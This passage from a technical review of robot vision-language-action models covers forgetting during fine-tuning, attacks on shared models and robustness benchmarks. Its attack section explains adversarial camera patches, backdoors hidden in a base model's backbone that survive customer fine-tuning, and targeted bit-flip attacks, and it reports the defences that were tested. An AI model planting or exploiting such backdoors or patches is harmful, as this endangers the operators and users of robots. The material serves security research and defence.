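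Part of the damage on the real robot came from the choice of demonstrations. When all thirty showed the green cube, the robot often went for the green cube regardless of the instruction. A model that ignores the text makes no extra errors on such data, so nothing in the training preserves its use of language. Splitting thirty demonstrations between two cubes in the same scene partly fixed this.

### What the backbone loses

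Even the first round of robot training can cause forgetting, because it turns a model for images and text into a policy. Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *TwinBrainVLA*, trained two image-and-text models on robot recordings and checked whether they could still answer questions about pictures. Qwen3-VL's score on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell which objects are in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%.

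This number probably exaggerates the loss of vision. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, and random guessing would score about 50%, so a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers. A robot doesn't need to answer such questions as long as it can still use its knowledge to choose actions.

Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Don't Blind Your VLA*. In their simulation, a robot arm had to put a carrot on one of several boards, each showing a different picture, following instructions such as "Put the object on the star". The grasp was always easy, so failures mostly reflected a wrong choice of board. They compared OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, with the image-and-text model it was built from. The image-and-text model can't move an arm, so they asked it where the right board was.

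| What the board shows | Original model | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with visual alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 69% | 69% | 82% |
| Shape | 59% | 40% | 48% |
| Public information sign | 62% | 24% | 30% |
| Weather icon | 62% | 32% | 27% |
| Traffic sign | 48% | 29% | 28% |
| Arrow | 47% | 26% | 24% |
| Laundry symbol | 37% | 30% | 29% |
| Odd or even number | 45% | 43% | 42% |

Performance on colour did not change. Kachaev and colleagues suggest this is because robot recordings contain many instructions and scenes in which colour matters, whereas weather icons hardly appear in them. OpenVLA did no better than guessing on signs, icons and arrows if there were three boards, as the answer options "left", "center" and "right" suggest. The comparison isn't perfect, since one model answered in words and the other by moving, but movement is unlikely to explain the losses because colour was unaffected.

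The last column shows results for the researchers' remedy. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty when the backbone's internal representation of an image drifted from that of a separate, frozen vision model. The penalty helped with colours and shapes but did little for the rest. When they instead froze OpenVLA's own image encoder, success rates were 5% or less in every test of generalization.

A hotel would have trouble spotting losses like these. A retrained robot could pass a test of carrying laundry but miss a "do not bleach" symbol that the original model could sometimes identify.

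### Training fewer weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the most common way to limit how much fine-tuning can change. It leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ as it was and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product acts as a correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so together they contain about 131,000 numbers, about 0.8% of the number in $W_0$.

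LoRA protects the backbone's general knowledge well. In *VLA-GSE*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL for robot control. Its score on MMStar, a test of image understanding, fell from 69.8 to 31.4 after full fine-tuning, but only to 68.1 after LoRA. However, under altered cameras, lighting and layouts, the LoRA version succeeded in 69.2% of simulated episodes, against 74.9% for the fully fine-tuned one. A backbone's test scores are therefore a poor substitute for robot trials.

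One suggestion is to make the robot data look more like what the model already knows. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, rewrote robot movements as ordinary text such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters", and trained only with LoRA. Their model kept over 85% of its original performance on questions about images. The text format may not be the reason, though. In scores listed by Jiang and colleagues, a version that represented movements with rarely used tokens retained about as much. The format seems to matter more for how well LoRA can learn control.

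LoRA protects earlier robot skills much less, as the 28.0% in the first table shows. The correction $BA$ may be small, but the model applies it during every task, including those that nobody meant to change. A developer can avoid this by keeping a separate correction for each task and switching between them. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that adds separate weights for each task. The method caused no forgetting, but training on one task didn't help with any other, so the result was in effect a set of specialists on top of a shared base.

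### Staying close to the old policy

Another family of remedies adds a penalty for change. Elastic weight consolidation estimates which weights mattered most for earlier tasks and makes it costly to move them. In reinforcement learning, developers more often penalise changes in behaviour. They keep a frozen copy of the old policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and compare its action probabilities with those of the new policy, $\pi_\theta$, for the observations $o$ in each batch $\mathcal{B}$ of training data:

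$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{o\in\mathcal{B}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies match and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the beta-factor model.

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, applied this penalty to OpenVLA. They held it constant for the first 100,000 steps of practice, then reduced it to zero over the next 200,000. After a million steps, the policy succeeded in 77% of episodes under unfamiliar conditions, compared with 64% without the penalty. Ordinary reinforcement learning needed two million steps to reach the same level.

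Poyarkov and colleagues did not measure whether the policy could still do older tasks, and there is reason to doubt that the penalty would preserve that ability, because it compares the two policies only on observations that come up during the new training. A robot practising with tumblers sees no towels, so the penalty can't detect a change in how it would fold one, except where the two tasks rely on the same behaviour.

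Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting even without such a penalty. Hu and colleagues trained policies on one simulated task after another, using LoRA and the robot's own attempts. They used no old data and nothing else to prevent forgetting. Average performance on earlier tasks fell by 0.3 and 1.0 points in two sets of tasks and rose by 2.4 points in a third. Forgetting rose significantly when they removed any one of the large pretrained model, LoRA, and learning from the model's own current attempts.

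A plausible explanation is that such training mostly makes the model repeat its own successful actions more often, which requires smaller changes than imitating a person who moves differently. The model must therefore already succeed sometimes, and the initial policies in these experiments succeeded in about 56% to 83% of episodes. Hu and colleagues thus show that a model can improve at skills it already has without much forgetting, which is easier than learning a skill it lacks.

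### Separate general and specialised parts

Some designs try to keep general knowledge and new skills in separate weights. In TwinBrainVLA, Yu and colleagues place a frozen copy of the image-and-text model beside a trainable one. At every layer, the trainable copy can use the frozen copy's representations but can't change them. With Qwen2.5-VL as the starting model, this design raised average success on four simulated tasks from 52.5% to 58.4%, but it requires running both copies.

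Jiang and colleagues' VLA-GSE uses smaller pieces, adding groups of eight low-rank corrections, called experts, throughout the backbone. One expert in each group is always active, and a small routing network chooses two of the other seven based on the input. The resulting model did about as well as the LoRA version on image questions and succeeded in 81.2% of the altered simulated episodes, better than both LoRA and full fine-tuning. It also did best on a real robot, with 82.5% against 65.8% for full fine-tuning.

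TwinBrainVLA and VLA-GSE both preserve what the backbone learned before robot training, but neither experiment tested whether a robot skill survives later updates. All tasks still share TwinBrainVLA's trainable copy and VLA-GSE's always-active experts, so training on tumbler tasks could interfere with towel tasks.

### Is mixing in old data enough?

The most optimistic answer comes from Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*. They trained π0 and GR00T N1.5, two pretrained robot models, on sequences of ten simulated tasks, and kept a sample of the data from each finished task to mix into later training. They measured forgetting for task $k$ as

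$$F_k = s_k(k) - \frac{s_k(k+1) + s_k(k+2) + \dots + s_k(K)}{K-k}$$

where $K$ is the number of tasks and $s_k(j)$ is the success rate on task $k$ once the model has trained on task $j$. The measure is therefore the success rate just after learning a task, minus the average success rate on it after each later round of training. If a robot succeeds in 90% of episodes when it first learns a task, and in 70% and then 50% after two further tasks, the value is 0.3.

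When 20% of the old data was kept, average forgetting was close to zero for the pretrained models, at −0.016 for π0 and 0.027 for GR00T, compared with 0.245 for a small model without pretraining. With 2% of the old data, forgetting in the pretrained models was still only about 0.1 to 0.2. Without any old data, it rose to between 0.56 and 0.76, and elastic weight consolidation hardly helped.

Yu and colleagues are much more pessimistic about mixing. When they trained a model on equal parts robot data and general questions about images, its image understanding still declined steeply. They conclude that mixing treats the symptoms of forgetting without solving the problem. Hancock and colleagues accept that mixing works but point out that it takes a lot of resources, and that finding the right proportions can require many rounds of training and robot trials.

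These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Liu and colleagues replayed recordings of the same tasks they later tested the robot on. Yu and colleagues used a sample of general questions to try to preserve a much broader ability, not all of which robots may need. Garg and colleagues' results fit the optimistic view, at least for listed tasks, since stored data kept their old tasks at 85.6%.

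How well a policy keeps skills that nobody thought to list depends on how it is retrained. Garg and colleagues compared two versions of the ALOHA policy on pushing and pouring, which were absent from both versions' fine-tuning data. One version had learned from human demonstrations of every listed task, and the other had rehearsed the base model's own behaviour on some of them. Six people who didn't know which version they were watching judged that the first attempted a push in 38% of trials when told to, and the second in 82%. For pouring or turning something over, the figures were 43% and 94%. The first version did better on the listed tasks, however, including 90% against 40% for putting laundry in a basket.

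Mixing in old data is therefore probably enough for skills that a developer has recorded and remembers to include, but it requires more training as the number of skills grows. If every task has the same amount of data and the hotel's supplier keeps 20% of it for each of nineteen old tasks, the old data amounts to 3.8 times the data for the new task. Keeping 2% reduces this to 0.38 times, but some forgetting returns.

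### A fix for one task is a change to all of them

The new checkpoint had a success rate of 93% on block stacking but about 29% averaged over all twelve tasks. A supplier who had tested only block stacking would have released it.

Even an average that includes the old tasks can mislead. Garg and colleagues also calculated an overall score from four groups of tests: old tasks, new tasks, unfamiliar objects and new combinations of skills. Rehearsing the model's own behaviour scored 56.8%, almost the same as the 57.0% for rehearsing stored data. The first method was 15 points worse on the old tasks but did better with unfamiliar objects. It averaged 70.6% on the old tasks even though its success rate at picking up two bottles at once fell from 98% to 48%, a drop that would matter more than the average to a hotel that uses its robots mainly for bottles.

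The supplier therefore has to compare the old and new checkpoints task by task, including tasks the update was not supposed to affect. Engineers call these comparisons regression tests and often combine them with a staged release.

If the tests reveal a loss, the skill may be recoverable. Liu and colleagues found that a few steps of fine-tuning could restore tasks on which a pretrained model had started to fail, which suggests much of the underlying knowledge remained. But this fine-tuning changes the shared weights again, so the supplier would have to retest all twenty tasks, and the hotel would need the old checkpoint in the meantime.

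## Can one attack or one corrupted weight disable many tasks?

The failures described so far were accidents, but an attacker who wanted to stop the hotel's robots could also exploit what the tasks share. The attacker might need twenty separate attacks to disable twenty unrelated specialist models, but a single attack could be enough if all the tasks run on one shared model.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on such attacks, which is scattered across robotics, computer security and AI alignment. It sorts attacks by whether they happen during training or while the robot is running, and treats every part of a VLA as a possible target. For instance, misleading images enter through the image encoder, and the language model has weaknesses such as following instructions inserted by an outsider. Training data are also a target because developers collect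 demonstrations from many sources, some possibly unvetted.

Sharing a model matters most when an attacker places a misleading pattern in front of the camera, hides a behaviour in a base model before others download it, or alters a few bits of the weights in a robot's memory.

### A printed pattern in view of the camera

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an attacker has computed to mislead a vision system. The attacker needs a model to test the pattern on, and if the robot's policy comes from a public base model, the attacker can download that model. The attacker then has to get the print into the robot's view, which wouldn't be hard in a hotel.

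In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed patches using OpenVLA and measured how well the patches worked against other models, treating those models' weights and training data as unknown. They ran the tests in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of ten tabletop tasks, which involve spatial arrangements, different objects, different goals and long sequences of steps. The patch covered about 5% of the camera image and did not hide any objects.

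One patch came from a version of OpenVLA tuned on simulated tasks, and another from a version trained on real-robot recordings. The table shows success rates averaged over the four groups of 100 episodes each.

| Attacked model | No patch | Patch made with simulated data | Patch made with real-robot data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model fine-tuned on all four groups | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
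| OpenVLA-OFT, a separate model fine-tuned on each group | 97% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0, which does not derive from OpenVLA | 92% | 86% | 83.5% |

A single pattern nearly disabled the first model across forty tasks, and the model succeeded in at most 10% of episodes in every group. Covering part of the image was not the main cause, because a patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's own success rate by only about 5 points.

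The first two rows also suggest that using one model for many tasks is riskier. Both used the same fine-tuning recipe, but the joint model lost far more than the four separate ones. Lu and colleagues also tested six older patch designs, and the joint model did worse in 13 of the 14 comparisons. However, there was only one joint model, so the difference could be a quirk of that checkpoint. Among the separate models, the one for long tasks fell to 3%, while the other three averaged 57%. This may be because the simulated patch came from a version of OpenVLA tuned on long tasks.

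Why would a patch work on a model that its maker has never seen? Lu and colleagues compared how two models represent the same images internally, and found that a single linear map from one to the other accounted for about 65% of the variation. If such a map exists, a patch that changes the first model's representation by $\Delta z$ must change the second model's by some $\Delta g$ of at least a certain size:

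$$\lVert\Delta g\rVert \ge \sigma_{\min}\,\lVert\Delta z\rVert - \varepsilon$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest factor by which the map can scale a change, and $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on the part that the map doesn't capture. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, a change of 10 in the attacker's model produces a change of at least 4 in the target. For models with little in common, $\sigma_{\min}$ may be close to zero and $\varepsilon$ large, in which case the formula doesn't guarantee any change in the target. Fine-tuned relatives are likely to stay similar because, as Li and colleagues note, developers usually freeze the image encoder or change it only lightly.

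This explains how a patch can work on related models, but not why it works on unrelated tasks. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) offers a convincing answer. A hotel robot needs to recognise glass for some tasks and cloth for others, but it needs to locate its own arm for all of them. Wang, Li and Xu examined how several patches change a model's internal representation of the scene. Some create robot-like features at the patch's location, as though a second arm had entered the picture. Others suppress the features of the real arm.

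π0 resisted the patches in the table because they came from an unrelated model. An attacker with access to π0 can do much more damage. In their tests, a suppressing patch made for π0 using only the spatial tasks cut its success from 85–95% to 8–40% across the four groups.

### Checking the camera against the joints

A patch can change where the model locates the arm in the image, but it can't change the readings from the sensors in the arm's joints. Wang and colleagues built a defence on this difference. From the joint readings, the shape of the robot and the position of the camera, their program calculates which small squares of the image should contain the arm. It then examines the model's visual features to see which squares look like robot to the model. The mismatch between the two is

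$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k\, d_k^2}$$

where $w_k$ is the share of robot-like evidence in square $k$, and $d_k$ is the distance from that square to the nearest one where the arm should be. If all the evidence is in the right place, $D$ is zero. If a patch attracts 10% of it to a spot five squares away, $D$ is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 25}$, or about 1.6. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the program makes the model ignore the squares that contribute most to the mismatch, a few at a time, until $D$ falls below the threshold or the program reaches a preset limit. The policy needs no retraining.

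An attacked image should have a higher $D$ than a clean one. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, this held for 97% to nearly 100% of random pairs with OpenVLA, depending on the attack, and for 95% to nearly 100% with π0. Detectors that used only the images worked well against some patches, but when Wang and colleagues added a picture of a second robot arm to the scene, the best of these detectors ranked only 78% of pairs correctly with OpenVLA.

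The defence raised OpenVLA's success rate under attack from 0–10% to 40–75%. Its success rate without an attack hardly changed from 53–78%. When a real robot arm had to put a toy duck in a bowl, the policy succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence.

Wang and colleagues also tested attacks designed with knowledge of how the defence works. The more strongly they required a patch to avoid detection, the less harm it did, until it was no worse than random noise. They tested this with only one type of attack and one group of tasks, so a cleverer attacker may still get past the defence.

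The defence does not cover a patch that disguises an object but not the arm. Such an attack would be narrower, but if three of a hotel's tasks involved tumblers, it could still disable all three. The calculation also requires the camera's exact position. Wang and colleagues tested changes in lighting and background, but if a cleaner nudged the camera, the program might raise a false alarm.

Most of the evidence on patches comes from simulation. The toy duck test covered one task, and Lu and colleagues' test on a real robot covered three, repeated three times. The robot failed every time with the patch in view, but the test was too small to give a reliable failure rate or to show whether one printed patch would disable all of a hotel robot's tasks.

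### A hidden behaviour in the base model

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger is present. *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used everyday objects as triggers. In one test, a robot arm could knock over a water bottle as instructed but failed whenever a blue mug was in the scene.

The attacker in this study controls a base model before its release and has no access to it afterwards. The attacker could be a dishonest employee of the developer, or someone who uploads an altered copy of a popular model. Customers then fine-tune the model on their own clean data, which mostly removed the hidden behaviour with an earlier type of backdoor.

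Whether a backdoor survives depends on where it is. Zhou and colleagues compared models before and after ordinary fine-tuning and found that the weights of the backbone had changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those of the action head. A behaviour planted in the backbone therefore stays largely intact. They express the harm left after fine-tuning as an attack success rate:

$$\text{ASR} = \left(1 - \frac{s_{\text{trigger}}}{c_{\text{trigger}}}\right)\cdot\frac{s_{\text{no trigger}}}{c_{\text{no trigger}}}$$

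Here $s$ is the task success rate of the backdoored model, and $c$ is that of a normal model. The first factor is the share of performance lost when the trigger is present. The second lowers the attack success rate if the backdoored model also does worse without the trigger, since a customer might then notice the problem. The product is capped at 1. On LIBERO's spatial tasks, the backdoored model succeeded in 2.0% of episodes with the trigger and 95.6% without it. A normal model succeeded in 96.2% and 96.9%, respectively, which gives an attack success rate of 96.6%.

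When Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor in the stable parts of OpenVLA, the average attack success rate on LIBERO was 95.3% after fine-tuning. It was 42.2% when they spread the backdoor over the whole model, and 10.8% when they put it in the parts that fine-tuning changes most. The next table shows average task success for the model with the backdoor in its stable parts.

| Model and tests | Normal model, no trigger | Backdoor, no trigger | Backdoor, trigger present | Attack success rate |
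|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.8% | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, four other simulated tasks | 42.7% | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA, three tasks on a real arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% |

On the real arm, the trigger reduced the robot's success rate from 28.3% to 5.3%. The attack success rate of 79.8% doesn't mean the trigger ruined four-fifths of the robot's work, because the robot already failed more than 70% of the time without it. The attack success rate also counts only failed tasks, so it doesn't show that an attacker could make the robot perform a specific action.

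Fine-tuning easily destroys old skills, as it did in Garg and colleagues' experiment, but it leaves a backdoor in place. A plausible explanation is that a skill requires the backbone and the action head to work together, which fine-tuning the head disrupts, while a backdoor can cause a failure if the backbone just passes a bad signal to whatever head follows it. If so, methods that protect the backbone from forgetting, such as freezing it, would probably protect a backdoor as well.

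This result also partly supports the Stanford report's warning that adapted models inherit the defects of their base model. It may not apply to accidental defects, though, because those aren't deliberately placed in the most stable part of the model. Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor in different places in three attempts, and their results suggest that a defect in the action head would fade much more than one in the backbone.

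Simple defences did little to stop the attack. Heavy image compression lowered its success rate on OpenVLA from 95.3% to 87.5%. Adding image noise lowered it only to 91.5%, since a trigger such as a blue mug is still recognizable in a noisy image. An audit that reset a fifth of the model's modules left the rate at 90.4%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future defences could look for parts of a model that stay unusually static during fine-tuning, but this may be difficult because the backbone hardly changes in clean models either.

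Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because a supplier can run any number of episodes on all twenty tasks without triggering it if no test scene contains the trigger. Customers therefore depend heavily on knowing where a checkpoint came from and whether anyone has altered it. Of the three attacks, this one requires the most privileged access, but it could spread the furthest, because every customer who downloads the base model receives the backdoor.

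### A few wrong bits in memory

To fit a large model on a robot's computer, developers often store each weight as an 8-bit integer. Flipping a single bit can change a weight greatly. For example, 5 is 00000101 in binary, and flipping the first bit turns it into −123. An attacker might cause such errors with Rowhammer, a technique that accesses some rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip.

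Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how many bit flips it takes to disable a policy. A version of OpenVLA that outputs actions as tokens, as a language model outputs words, succeeded in 88% of episodes on LIBERO's spatial tasks. After three carefully chosen flips, it failed in all 50 test episodes. Disabling it on the other three groups of tasks took between one and five flips.

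By comparison, the policy still succeeded in about 90% of episodes on average after 300 random flips. The model has roughly 56 billion bits, so a random fault is very unlikely to hit the few that matter. Accidental memory errors are therefore less of a concern, at least with integer weights. When Gao and colleagues used 16-bit floating-point weights, ten random flips were enough to produce invalid outputs, because flipping one exponent bit can make a weight enormous.

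The number of flips needed depends strongly on the action head. Policies that output tokens or calculate the movement in one step failed after one to five flips. Policies with flow-matching heads withstood many more. π0 failed completely after about 100 flips and π0.5 after 300. The repeated passes of a flow-matching head may shrink a disturbance. Gao and colleagues found some evidence for this by disturbing the random noise that the head starts with. Only 16% to 38% of the disturbance remained in π0's final action, though they caution that this doesn't establish the cause.

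The sturdiness may also partly reflect the limits of the search for damaging bits. An earlier version of Gao and colleagues' search needed about 1,000 flips to disable π0, while the final version needed about 100, so a better search could need even fewer.

Even a small error in each movement can be enough to make a task fail. Three flips changed the token-based policy's individual actions only modestly, but the errors added up over an episode of about 200 steps. The long tasks were the most fragile and failed after a single flip.

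In the OpenVLA models, most of the damaging bits were in an early layer of the language model and in the action head, and in π0 most were in the last layer of the action head. Every task uses these layers, so damage there could affect every task. Gao and colleagues tried only one task on hardware, so it is unknown whether the damage would affect all tasks on a real robot.

This concentration helps with defence. Gao and colleagues protected the early layer of OpenVLA, which holds 3.1% of the weights, and repeated the search on the rest. The policy still succeeded in 80% of episodes after three bit flips and 60% after 100. When they protected a random 3% of the weights instead, it succeeded in only 10% of episodes after three flips. Protecting the action head alone was useless. On π0, even protecting 14% of the action head failed, because the search found other damaging bits.

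A more dependable option is memory that detects and corrects errors in all the weights. For a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights, Gao and colleagues estimate that this takes about 0.9 GB of extra memory, plus time for checking. Protecting only 3.1% of the weights this way would take less than 30 MB. The difference may matter on a small robot, but a company with enough memory has little reason to protect only the layers it guesses an attacker would choose.

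Bit flips can also create a backdoor. Gao and colleagues tried this without success, because their altered policy failed even without the trigger. In *FlipVLA*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) created a backdoor in simulation with 68 flips. They report attack success rates of 90% to 100%, with a loss of at most 1.5 percentage points in normal scenes.

These attacks are much harder to carry out than you might expect from the small number of flips required. The attacker has to know the exact weights and run a program on a computer that shares memory with the policy. The program must then flip particular bits, and the memory chip affects which bits it can reach. Gao and colleagues cite an attack on a graphics card that produced eight flips. One to five flips may therefore be feasible if the program can reach the right bits, but Gao and colleagues don't claim that anyone could produce the 100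 to 300 flips needed for a flow-matching head.

In their test on a real robot, a collaborator wrote 100 altered weights directly into a π0.5 policy that placed a block in a bowl, so this test did not involve a memory attack either. The robot failed all 20 trials. It succeeded in 14 of 20 with the original weights and in 16 of 20 with 100 random changes. The test shows what such damage would do to a robot, but not whether an attacker could cause it.

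If the policy runs on the robot itself, a successful attack affects one machine, and reloading the weights from a clean copy repairs it. An attack on a hosted service could affect several robots, because they may depend on one copy of the weights in a server's memory. Servers can usually spare the memory for full error correction, so it makes most sense to require it there.

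## Which disturbances hurt many tasks at once, and how is this tested?

A hotel robot can start failing at several tasks in one morning without an attack or a bad update, for example because a cleaner bumped a camera or someone left the robot's arm in an unusual position overnight. Researchers look for such weaknesses with perturbation tests. They run the policy on a fixed set of tasks and starting states under normal conditions, then change one thing, such as the camera's angle, and run it again from the same starting states.

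Comparing episodes matched by starting state shows how many outcomes changed in each direction, not just the net change in success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds from 90 of 100 starting states under normal conditions and from 80 after the camera moves. That 10-point drop could mean that 10 episodes went from success to failure, or that 18 did and 8 others went from failure to success.

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* sorts changes into visual, semantic and behavioural ones. Roughly, these are changes in how the scene looks, what the instruction means, and how the robot has to move. A new lamp is a visual change. Starting the arm in a new place is at least partly a behavioural change, because a movement that used to reach a cup no longer does.

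### Forty tasks on a simulated table

Many recent tests use LIBERO, the simulator from the experiments on patches and backdoors. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists LIBERO's forty tasks, which fall into four groups. In the Spatial group, the arm picks up a black bowl from ten places and puts it on a plate. In the Object group, it puts ten groceries in a basket. The Goal group mostly reuses the same few objects for different tasks, such as putting the bowl on the stove or opening a drawer. The Long tasks usually take several steps, such as putting two moka pots on the stove.

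Half of the forty LIBERO tasks consist of moving a bowl to a plate or a grocery item to a basket. It would be less surprising for these tasks to fail together than for a hotel job with towels and one with tumblers to do so. The forty LIBERO tasks cover much less variety than forty hotel jobs would.

### Changing one thing at a time

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test that much of the later work uses or extends. It tested ten models under seven kinds of disturbance, each applied separately. The table shows success rates for five of the models.

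| Model | No change | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Object layout | Image noise | Wording | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% | 76.7% | 81.5% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 72.3% | 51.4% | 73.2% | 68.2% | 92.5% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% | 79.4% | 61.0% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
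| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 70.3% | 75.8% | 63.3% | 73.0% | 67.7% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 34.3% | 25.3% | 71.8% | 59.1% | 80.0% |

Averaged over all ten models, success was about 28% with a changed camera and 31% with a changed starting pose, compared with 61% for lighting and 68% for background. The camera changes varied widely in size, although Fei and colleagues call some of the changes they tested modest. They rotated the camera in place by 2° to 10°, and also moved it to as much as twice its normal distance or 15° to 75° around the scene. A cleaner bumping the camera would usually cause a change at the small end of that range.

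Rewording the instruction seemed fairly harmless, but apparently only because the models had learned which movement goes with which scene and made little use of the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success on the grocery tasks hardly changed. When they told models to fetch a different item from the same scene, success fell almost to zero. In one case, the robot was told to pick up the butter but picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training.

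Ignoring instructions could affect every task, but a standard test won't reveal it if each scene has only one familiar task. It is easier to see in the Goal group, where the scenes are so similar that the robot needs the instruction to know what to do. When instructions were reworded, one version of OpenVLA-OFT, trained jointly on all forty tasks, succeeded in 48% of episodes in the Goal group and 88% to 99% in the other three groups.

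### Newer models, and what a "robot" change means

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran the LIBERO-Plus tests on six newer systems. Average success was 58% with a changed camera, 60% with a "robot" change and 95% with changed lighting. One of the six, π0.5, succeeded in 70.6% of episodes with a changed camera and 75.1% with a robot change, compared with 13.8% and 6.0% for its predecessor, π0, on the same benchmark. Using one model for many tasks therefore does not make these weaknesses inevitable.

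Performance under normal conditions predicted robustness poorly. The six systems scored within 1.6 points of each other under normal conditions (96.5% to 98.1%), but ranged from 70.7% to 85.3% under altered ones, excluding changes to wording. π0.5 had the lowest score under normal conditions and the highest under altered ones. The rank correlation between the two scores was −0.37, but six systems are too few for a reliable estimate. Wang and colleagues consider only three of their six reproductions faithful enough for strict comparison. Those three differed by 1.4 points under normal conditions and 14.6 under altered ones, so the main finding doesn't depend on the other three.

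The LIBERO-Plus robot tests keep the same arm and change its joint angles at the start of the episode, although the paper describes this as a change in "robot appearance or embodiment". Other benchmarks use similar names for different changes. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) moves the gripper to a different starting position and angle. Chen and colleagues leave the arm where it is but give the policy false readings of its position. In *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), "Pose-Randomization" moves the objects. A policy could cope with one of these changes and fail at another, so it would be a mistake to pool the results as "robot robustness".

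Chen and colleagues tested seven models with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. The models' success rates fell from 79–97% under normal conditions to an average of 40–63% under disturbance. The next table gives results for four of the models under six disturbances at the strongest setting.

| Disturbance at its strongest | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | UniVLA | TBD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 97.0% | 79.0% | 95.5% |
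| Movements delayed by five steps | 14.5% | 35.0% | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| 40% of the image covered | 7.5% | 21.5% | 8.0% | 19.0% |
| False readings of the gripper's position | 11.5% | 31.0% | 11.0% | 32.5% |
| Motion blur | 2.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 64.5% |
| Three irrelevant clauses in the instruction | 0.0% | 71.0% | 47.5% | 60.5% |
| Brighter or darker light | 65.0% | 74.5% | 45.0% | 66.5% |

Delays hurt all seven models, and longer delays hurt them more. This makes sense because, in any task, a delayed command responds to a scene that has since changed. Motion blur and extra clauses severely hurt some models but hurt others much less.

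The overall drop in success rates in *LIBERO-MOR* probably exaggerates the effect of the disturbances. Success rates fell by roughly 20 to 35 points even at the mildest settings. π0.5 dropped from 97% to 74% when the light changed by a tenth, but did no worse when it changed by three quarters. It succeeded in 75.5% of episodes with one extra object on the table and in 93% with five. Chen and colleagues don't explain the initial drop. I would guess that episodes timed out, because a limit of 220 steps could be too short for many of the ten long tasks, for which Sawada and Kasahara allow 520, but the clean runs supposedly had the same limit. Differences between disturbances and between strengths are therefore more informative here than the drop from the clean score.

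### Why a moved camera affects every task

Suppose a camera looks at a cup one metre away. From its demonstrations, the policy has learned how far to reach for an object that appears at a particular point in the image. If someone turns the camera by an angle $\alpha$, the cup appears where a different spot on the counter used to appear. For a camera at distance $d$, that spot is about

$$e \approx d\,\tan\alpha$$

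away from the cup. At one metre, a turn of 5° gives an error of almost 9 cm, enough to miss the cup. The formula contains nothing about cups or instructions, so a policy that relied on the old relation would miss a towel or a soap dish in the same place by the same distance. A brighter lamp changes the colours in the image but leaves the cup where it was.

Results with a wrist camera provide some evidence for this explanation. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, and Fei and colleagues changed only the outside camera. After the change, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera succeeded in 59.7% of episodes, and the version without one in 16.8%. The wrist camera also helps with lighting. When the researchers blacked out the outside view, some models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes. The original OpenVLA, which has only the outside view, fell from 76.5% to 4.4% when the lighting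 changed. Lighting can therefore also disable many tasks if a policy depends on a single view.

When the arm starts in a new pose, the outside camera still shows the cup in its usual place, but the arm needs a different movement to reach it. If a policy has in effect memorised "30 cm forward, then down", an arm that starts 10 cm too far left will finish 10 cm too far left, unless the policy corrects the error on the way. Moving the objects creates a similar problem. Fei and colleagues found that several models performed well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target was in a new place.

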